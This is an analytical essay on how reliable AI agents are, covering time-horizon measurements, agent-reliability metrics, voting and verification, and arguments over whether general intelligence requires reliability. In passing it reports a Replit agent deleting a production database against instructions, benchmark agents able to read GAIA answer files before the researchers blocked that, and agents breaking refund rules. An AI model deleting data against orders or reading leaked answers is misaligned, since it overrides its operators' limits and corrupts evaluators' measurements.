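Faisal doesn't give the success level for the working week. If it is METR's usual 50%, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and the 99% horizon about 35 minutes, using Ord's ratios. With GPT-5's ratio, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which adds to the uncertainty.

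Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its staff score the designs, none of which was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below METR's standard. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this difference to training. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks whose answers software can't check, such as choosing a research direction, than to coding or mathematics. Mistakes would also be harder to fix mid-task without such a check, though METR has too few judgment tasks to measure how success on them falls as they get longer.

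### Marcus and the human comparison

In May 2026, Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview's 16-hour result. He argued that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't measure it. He pointed out that the 80% version shows much shorter tasks, that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that the tasks cover software, not intelligence in general.

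A buyer can learn little from a 50% horizon about how an agent will perform unsupervised. But an agent that succeeds half the time can still be valuable if somebody can judge its work quickly. Suppose a job takes an engineer 16 hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the engineer redoes the half that fail, the average job takes 1 + 0.5 × 16, or 9 hours of human work. If nobody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones, half of what the company delivers is defective.

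Others reply to Marcus that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so AI should be compared with human reliability rather than a fixed percentage. METR's human testers often failed, and by August 2025 GPT-5 had longer time horizons than they did at both 50% and 80% success rates. The fitted curves for GPT-5 and the testers cross at about 4.5 hours, where both succeeded a little more than a third of the time. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. Extending the human curve to one-month tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, which makes 50% look like an odd requirement for human-level AI.

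On this human-relative measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months up to late 2025, compared with every seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The measure then broke down with Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve was so nearly parallel to the human one that they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point would fall to 36 minutes.

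METR considers the human success rates weak evidence because its testers had too little incentive to keep trying. In a job, someone who gets stuck can ask a colleague or take another day, and usually knows that the work isn't finished. The 3% figure is also an extrapolation to month-long tasks from tasks that mostly take less than a day. The argument for comparing AI with people is sound, but these data can't show that any model is as reliable as a competent professional on long tasks.

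METR has since tried a comparison that doesn't use success rates. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The test was to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since replaced by stronger models, reached meaningful horizons, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

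### Research work at OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it. Two AI companies have published data on work their own staff gave to agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

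| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

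I estimated the horizons by drawing METR's type of curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges for each month. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, from 51 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to about 16. These estimates are rough because a small change in either point can shift the curve considerably. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

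Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' charts. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, he estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is 9 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

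Some of that gap was predictable, because an expert who knows a project may finish in an hour what takes METR's testers ten hours, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. According to Naam, people had estimated the effect of this familiarity at up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four to explain. Messy instructions and stricter standards are the obvious candidates.

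The growth rates are harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. They may assign harder tasks as they come to trust it, which would hide progress. They may also learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would exaggerate progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could come from such changes. Naam's evidence that agents are much less reliable in real work than on benchmarks is therefore stronger than his evidence that the gap is widening.

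Google's safety report on its own model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although agents were automating some parts of it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Freelance projects

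The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, animations and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of projects.

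By November 2026 the best score was far higher. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In May, Marcus had predicted that Mythos Preview would score below 20% and perhaps below 10%. Fable 5.2's score doesn't test that forecast, which was about a different model.

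According to Anthropic's figure, Fable 5.2's work fell short of the freelancer's on 58.7% of projects. Like the refund agent's average, this score doesn't show whether the model would fail on the same projects every time, so a client can't use it to tell which work is safe to hand over.

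## Whether more capable models are more reliable, and what else helps

A model's average score can rise because it solves more tasks every time or because it solves more tasks some of the time. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues tries to separate the two. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and it concludes that over 24 months accuracy rose rapidly but reliability improved only slightly. That conclusion depends heavily on how the study defines reliability.

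### The twelve metrics

The study uses two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the remaining 26.

Under the protocol, each agent attempts every task five times with the same wording, then attempts five paraphrases of it written by GPT-4o. In other runs, the test software makes tools fail 20% of the time, or renames fields and changes date formats. After each task, the agent rates its own confidence, and a language model checks the record for broken rules.

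| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure |
| | Action types | Similarity of the mix of actions across runs |
| | Action order | Similarity of the sequence of actions across runs |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy |
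| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Rewording | Accuracy on paraphrases, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

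Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and uses only the Brier metric for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

Outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

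(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

The first version of this formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* comes from that version, and is actually the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. The corrected scores for the 15 agents, which are on the team's public dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

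The formula gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but chance agreement between runs raises its average score to 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

### Results by dimension

These are the dashboard's averages over the two benchmarks for seven of the agents, from older models to newer ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Rewording |
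|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

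**Consistency** improved little. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5. It answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA equals the best in the study, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Agents also varied more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they chose. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in action types and 0.53 for consistency in order.

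Resource use also varied. The metric for this is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, averaged over the types of resource. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which means its resource use typically varied by about half the mean. An airline could tolerate that more easily than inconsistent refunds, but it would find budgeting difficult.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The test settings may also have contributed. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, which removed most of the randomness from any small, older model without a reasoning mode. Reasoning models don't offer that control, so they ran on their default settings and kept their randomness.

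**Robustness** to tool faults was high from the start. Eleven of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy when tools failed, usually by trying again or finding another method. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where robustness scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the best overall score on GAIA scored only 0.77 for rewording, as its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% on the paraphrases. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can start with the wrong web search and never recover, whereas the airline's tools allow fewer such mistakes. Some of GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have omitted an important detail.

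**Predictability** improved only in part. Calibration rose from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is worse than chance, to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. It didn't improve on GAIA, where Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73, GPT-5.5 0.76 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.57.

**Safety** improved greatly on the airline tasks. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but that is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40. The score is 1 minus the average severity, with low-severity violations counted as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. GPT-5.5's average severity was therefore 0.6, which means at least a fifth of its attempts with violations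 included a high-severity one. However, it had only about five attempts with violations, and a language model judged them.

The study also argues that its metrics could have warned of real failures, including one in which the coding company Replit's agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but the team drew the connection afterwards and didn't test that agent.

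### What counts as a small improvement

Claude 3 Haiku fails five tasks in six but still scores 0.69 on overall reliability. From that starting point, reliability could not have risen as steeply as accuracy did. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, but a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy goes with a gain of only about 0.03 in reliability.

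Part of that correlation comes from the metrics themselves. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration score and Brier metric both equal its accuracy, so it becomes more "predictable" just by being right more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this on GAIA, with an accuracy of 79%, a calibration score of 0.79 and a Brier metric of 0.80.

Something similar happened on the airline tasks, where the study's charts show that all agents were severely overconfident. Adding each agent's calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough average confidence of about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5. Calibration improved over two years because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed.

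The dashboard's figures for single agents also show how much consistency improved on tasks the agents could do. These figures are on the pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but the numbers fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts gives that figure.

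With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 therefore means agreement on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. Combining this with the number of successes narrows down how many tasks each agent always solved:

| Agent | Successes in 78 attempts | Always solved | Mixed results | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 1 to 3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16 to 18 tasks |
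| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The study's measure of consistency hardly changed, since the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. But the number of tasks handled correctly every time, which is what an airline wants, rose from at most three to at least 18. The study's measure helps a buyer judge how well one trial run predicts the next, but calling the improvement in reliability "small" is misleading if reliable means getting the same task right on every attempt.

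Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capable models will automatically be reliable by saying that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching. But accuracy puts a minimum on consistency well before it reaches 100%. If a is the average accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The reply is right for agents that succeed on 60% or 80% of tasks, but it gets weaker as benchmark scores approach 100%.

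The GAIA results support the study's conclusion better. GPT-5.5 answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was 0.60, hardly above GPT-5.2's 0.58. With five runs per question, a score of 0.60 means that between 38% and 58% of questions had the same result every time. GAIA's open-ended web searches probably let runs diverge more than the airline's fixed set of tools does.

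### How far the study reaches

With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of a score, so the difference in consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to one task. Faulty tasks have an even larger effect. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error, and an agent that was confident in it looks overconfident. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the original airline set and 71.8% on the 26 checked tasks, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

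The team also found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers or look them up in online copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both routes for the final version. The team used only one agent design for each benchmark, so the results can't separate a model's reliability from that of the software around it.

The dashboard's biggest gap now is its lack of recent models. In late November 2026, the newest it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Tests on other tasks suggest that rates of consistent success have kept rising. For example, on the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run of a task far more often than GPT-5.2 did.

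### Systematic and random errors

Zhou and colleagues were more pessimistic about scale in an earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), which compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more post-training gave more right answers, but they also tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions the earlier ones had avoided. The study found no range of easy questions on which the models never erred. Larger models did cope better with different phrasings.

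A model can become more accurate and less trustworthy at the same time. Suppose an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and avoids answering 40, while its successor gets 50 right, gets 45 wrong and avoids answering five. A user who can't check the answers now gets 15 more wrong ones. This pattern came from how developers trained models at the time, not from size itself. Gemini 4 Carbon, a far more capable model, left unanswered most of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right.

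*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) asks whether errors become more random as models and tasks grow. It splits them with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of an agent's error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Suppose the right refund is $10. An agent that always pays $12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. An agent that pays $8 half the time and $12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4. The paper calls the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

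The paper is mainly about AI systems that do harm. Harm from high bias would look like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, while harm from high variance would look like an industrial accident. The paper tests the "hot mess theory", a 2023 conjecture by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. Errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

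Error-incoherence is the share of error that is random, so it can rise even as random errors become rarer. The airline results illustrate this if a failure counts as erratic when the same agent solved that task on another run. Claude 3 Haiku had between 8 and 14 erratic failures out of 62, or 13% to 23%. GPT-5.5 had between 7 and 10 out of 16, or 44% to 63%. GPT-5.5 probably had fewer erratic failures, but they made up a much larger share of its failures because it had far fewer systematic ones. A user who looks only at a strong model's failures will see mostly erratic ones, and may wrongly conclude that the model has become more erratic.

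The split also matters for choosing a remedy, since repeating a run can cancel out only the random part.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models in the Princeton study, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They showed no significant gain in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on the airline tasks.

Extra reasoning helps much less when the model starts from wrong or missing information, as with the misread pictures in Humanity's First Exam. More steps also create more places for two runs to diverge, which fits the finding that errors become more incoherent as reasoning gets longer. A higher effort setting can even lower an agent's accuracy.

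Claude and Gemini agents took many more actions on GAIA's harder questions than on its easy ones. Accuracy still fell with difficulty, and costs became less predictable for most models.

### Voting over several runs

Suppose a model takes a majority vote over five independent runs. If each run is right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

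If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.8, taking the majority vote of five independent answers raises accuracy from 80% to 94% (0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, the probabilities of three, four and five correct answers). At a probability of 0.4, voting lowers accuracy to 32%, because each answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

The second figure applies when the wrong runs all give the same answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If the wrong answers were all different, two right answers out of five would win the vote, and a model that is right 40% of the time would be right 66% of the time with voting. Voting therefore works best on questions with many possible wrong answers, none of them common.

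Majority voting helps less when a model repeats the same errors across its answers. A model with an average accuracy of 80% could be always right on half of its tasks and right 60% of the time on the other half. Taking the majority of five answers raises the 60% to 68%, so the average rises only to 84%. If the model is always right on 80% of tasks and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%.

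The airline results look more like these cases than like the textbook one. Given the numbers of successes and tasks with mixed results, a majority vote over GPT-5.5's three runs would have been right on either 19 or 21 of the 26 tasks (73% or 81%), compared with an average of 79.5% for single runs. Voting would have tripled the cost and raised accuracy by about one percentage point at best.

An airline would also have to keep the agent from paying anyone until the votes from all five runs were counted, or it might issue five refunds. And voting only works if a program can compare the answers, which it can do with refund amounts but not with essays.

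Using different models for the votes should help to the extent that they fail on different tasks. Having several copies of one model talk to each other is less promising. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that agents passing work along a chain, without new outside information, can do no better than a single ideal decision-maker with the same information. They also cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation completed more tasks but broke more authorization rules.

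Parallel agents can still help by dividing up work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting, which uses four agents by default, got better results in less time than a single agent on three benchmarks. OpenAI's charts compare scores and speed, so they don't show whether the results became more consistent.

### Checks from outside the model

A check that brings in new information can improve reliability far more than a vote among a model's answers. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on 1% of its attempts. A vote would almost certainly fail. But if a program such as Lean rejects every invalid proof, the model has a 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, chance of producing a valid one in 500 independent attempts. With such a check, the measure that matters to the user is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

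The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a given formal statement. A person must still check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, and most tasks have no formal statement. For example, software can verify that a refund doesn't exceed the fare, but not that a passenger's account of a bereavement is true.

Imperfect checks also become dangerous when the model is weak. If a check passes 99% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 80% of the time, 97.5% of the results that pass are correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, that share falls to 9%, and the rest are mistakes the check missed. Retrying until a result passes will then usually produce a wrong answer.

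In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that reliability comes mainly from a system's architecture. His example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of driverless service vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model proposes a cause and a remedy. Other software checks that the proposed commands are well formed and permitted, runs a simulation, and allows only reversible actions within set limits, such as reducing the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the system does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

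This is sound engineering, and it limits the damage from errors nobody predicted. However, the chapter argues from design principles and doesn't measure how many failures such an architecture prevents. The architecture also can't make a model succeed at a task it is unable to do. If an airline's refund agent passes every doubtful proposal to staff, it is safe, but the airline has automated only the easy cases.

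### Training a model to decline

Developers can also reward a model for declining when it is unsure, and some evidence suggests this is happening. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 on AA-Omniscience, 12 points more than Opus 4.6, mainly because it hallucinated less rather than because it knew more. If a model gives fewer wrong answers but about the same share of right ones, it must be leaving more questions unanswered or only partly answered. Whether Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 to do so is not public.

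Declining helps only if the model can tell its likely failures from its successes. This ability, called discrimination, is among the areas where the Princeton study found the least progress. Suppose an agent that is right 80% of the time hands 20 of every 100 requests to the staff. If it picks them at random, it passes on, on average, 16 it would have handled correctly and 4 it would have got wrong, and its error rate on the rest is still 20%. If it picked exactly the 20 it would get wrong, it would make no errors on the rest.

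When Rabanser and colleagues set aside the airline results in which agents were least confident, most agents' accuracy on the rest was about the same as if results had been set aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline would therefore learn little by asking most of these agents which refunds to check. On GAIA, however, most agents had some ability to identify their failures.

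## Arguments for and against reliability as a requirement for general intelligence

An airline has good commercial reasons to want a refund agent that rarely fails, but those reasons don't settle whether a system has to be reliable to count as generally intelligent. People who think reliability is required make three arguments. The first is based on the meaning of "general intelligence", the second on what unreliability suggests about how a model gets its answers, and the third on the work that people expect an AGI to do.

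### The argument from meaning

1. General intelligence is the ability to succeed in a wide range of environments.
2. A system that fails erratically in an environment lacks the ability to succeed there.
3. So a system that fails erratically in many environments is not generally intelligent.

Premise 1 is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. Premise 2 is the weak point, because their formula scores an agent by its expected reward, which depends only on the average over runs.

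Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, proved a general version of this objection. (Hutter was one of the team.) They combine several agents by lottery. At the start of each interaction, the combined agent draws one of its members at random, with probabilities w₁ to wₙ, and acts as that member until the end. Its expected reward in any environment is the weighted average of its members' expected rewards, so its intelligence score is a weighted average too:

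Υ(lottery) = w₁ × Υ(π₁) + … + wₙ × Υ(πₙ)

A fair lottery between an agent that scores 0.8 and one that scores 0.4 scores 0.6, the same as a steady agent with a score of 0.6. The same is true of every measure that adds up weighted expected rewards, so on such a measure neither reliability nor randomness raises the score in itself. Because the lottery's score is an average, at least one of its agents scores as high as the lottery does.

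*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses two imaginary models to show how a pass rate can hide differences in reliability. One solves six out of ten tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The other solves nine of the ten on some attempts, but none of them on all four attempts. Both would average 60% if, for example, the second model had a 75% chance of solving each of six tasks, a 50% chance on each of three, and no chance on the last.

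| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in four runs (pass@4) | 60% | 88% |
| Success on all four runs (pass^4) | 60% | 21% |
| Outcome consistency in the Princeton study | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If the ten tasks are equally weighted environments, Legg and Hutter's formula gives the two agents the same score, though most users would prefer one to the other.

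The formula does penalise variation within a single interaction. Suppose each of the ten environments pays a reward only if the agent solves the same task four times in a row. The steady agent's expected reward is 0.6, while the erratic agent's is only 0.21 because its success is random on each attempt. But an agent that randomised once at the start and kept the result would still have an expected reward of 0.6. Language models sample every token at random, so their variation is mostly the kind that lowers expected reward. An erratic model will therefore score badly on long tasks, but only because its average reward on those tasks is low.

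Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argues against premise 2 by comparing large models to the ENIAC of 1945. The ENIAC counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many different things, although today's computers are far more reliable. On this view, large models already have the key property, generality, and reliability can follow later.

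The analogy shows that a machine can be both general and unreliable, but it is less convincing as a comparison between the ENIAC and a language model. When a component fails in a computer, engineers can find and replace it, and the design specifies what the repaired machine will compute. A language model that miscounts the mugs in a picture has no broken part, and there is no specification that would give the right count.

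### Definitions that do penalise variation

The argument from meaning needs a different definition of general intelligence to succeed. Marcus's 2022 definition includes reliability comparable to that of people, but this makes reliability a requirement only by stipulation, and anyone who rejects that conclusion can also reject the definition.

The averages Fourati proposes penalise variation between abilities. They would also penalise variation between runs if testers applied them to the results of single runs. The geometric mean of four results, each scored 1 or 0, is 1 if all four runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is pass^4. The expected value of the best of four results is pass@4. Legg and Hutter's expected reward lies between these two, and the phrase "ability to succeed" does not settle which of the three is right. People ordinarily say that a basketball player can make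 free throws even if she misses one in five.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a better-motivated alternative. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the agent's success rate at each level. The area under this curve is the agent's "capability". The agent's "generality" is highest when it succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at none beyond it, which makes the curve a single step.

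Suppose the ten tasks in the example run from difficulty 1 to 10 and the steady agent solves the six easiest. Its curve is a perfect step with an area of 6. The erratic agent's curve also has an area of 6 (six tasks at 0.75 and three at 0.5), so the two are equally capable, but the erratic agent is less general.

This definition fits the common complaint that a model can do olympiad mathematics but fails at something a child could do. However, it doesn't distinguish erratic failure from consistent failure on particular tasks. The curve averages over all tasks of the same difficulty, so an agent that always solves the same three-quarters of the easy tasks gets the same curve as one that solves each easy task three times in four. In an example by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents each average 0.625. One gets fairly even results on six groups of tasks but fails every problem in one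 of four subject areas, however easy. The other solves easy problems consistently and fails most hard ones, so it is the more general of the two.

The argument that general intelligence requires reliability by definition therefore works only with some definitions. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a generally intelligent system needs high average performance across many environments, including long ones, which leaves little room for error in practice. Under the definition by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, it must also succeed at almost everything that is easy. Neither definition makes consistency from run to run a separate requirement.

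### The argument from evidence

1. Right answers are good evidence of general intelligence only if they come from an ability that carries over to new cases.
2. If irrelevant changes often turn a model's right answers into wrong ones, the right answers probably came from a shortcut.
3. Irrelevant changes do often have this effect on current models.
4. So the right answers of current models are poor evidence of general intelligence.

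This conclusion is weaker than the previous one because unreliability here is only a symptom, which could have another cause. Variation between runs is also much weaker evidence than a failure caused by rewording. If a model answers an easy question correctly on 97 runs out of 100, the three errors may be due to random sampling.

The best-known version of this dispute took place in *Nature* in 2026. In a February comment, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen wrote that current large language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They reason that people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*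 quotes their view that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

Chen and colleagues propose three levels of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading models have reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third. According to Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability from AI when nobody demands it of a person.

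Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature*. The longer version, which Marcus introduced in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that the core properties of general intelligence are flexibility, generality and reliability, and that all three remain elusive. It objects that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or similar material, so high scores are weak evidence about anything else. It cites medical tests in which models still gave accurate answers when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes. A model that gets a case right without the key information can't be relying on that information, as one would expect from premise 2.

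Some of the reply's other material is less helpful to its case. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that robustness was at the core of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but robustness raises the score in that definition's formula only by raising the average. They also cite Hendrycks and colleagues on the importance of dependable performance, although that team's score gives no points for consistency across attempts. Finally, they describe pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. They reasonably say that this does not show abstract thought, but the example also shows that success on new cases is not enough to prove understanding.

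Premise 3 is true of some subjects but not others. Rewording and small visual changes still cause the best models to make mistakes on easy questions about pictures. In mathematics, leaked answers can't explain the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and released in November 2026. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the preprint of the reply, acknowledges that models have correctly solved some open problems but treats this as performance on individual tasks. That position was easier to defend in early 2026 than it is now. The argument from evidence is best applied to one ability at a time. On current results, it counts heavily against models' visual perception but hardly at all against their mathematics.

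### Whether people make the same kinds of error

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that people are unreliable too. Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often state the resulting errors with confidence. People also get tired, and their choices can change with the wording of a question. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a health programme that was certain to save 200 of 600 people. Only 22% of a second group chose the same programme when told that 400 of the 600 would die. Few would conclude that the participants lacked general intelligence.

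Error counts don't consistently separate people from models. The human raters of *Humanity's First Exam* made more errors than the top models, but people did far better than any model on the everyday scenes of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. If errors alone disqualified a system from general intelligence, whether people or models qualified would depend on the test.

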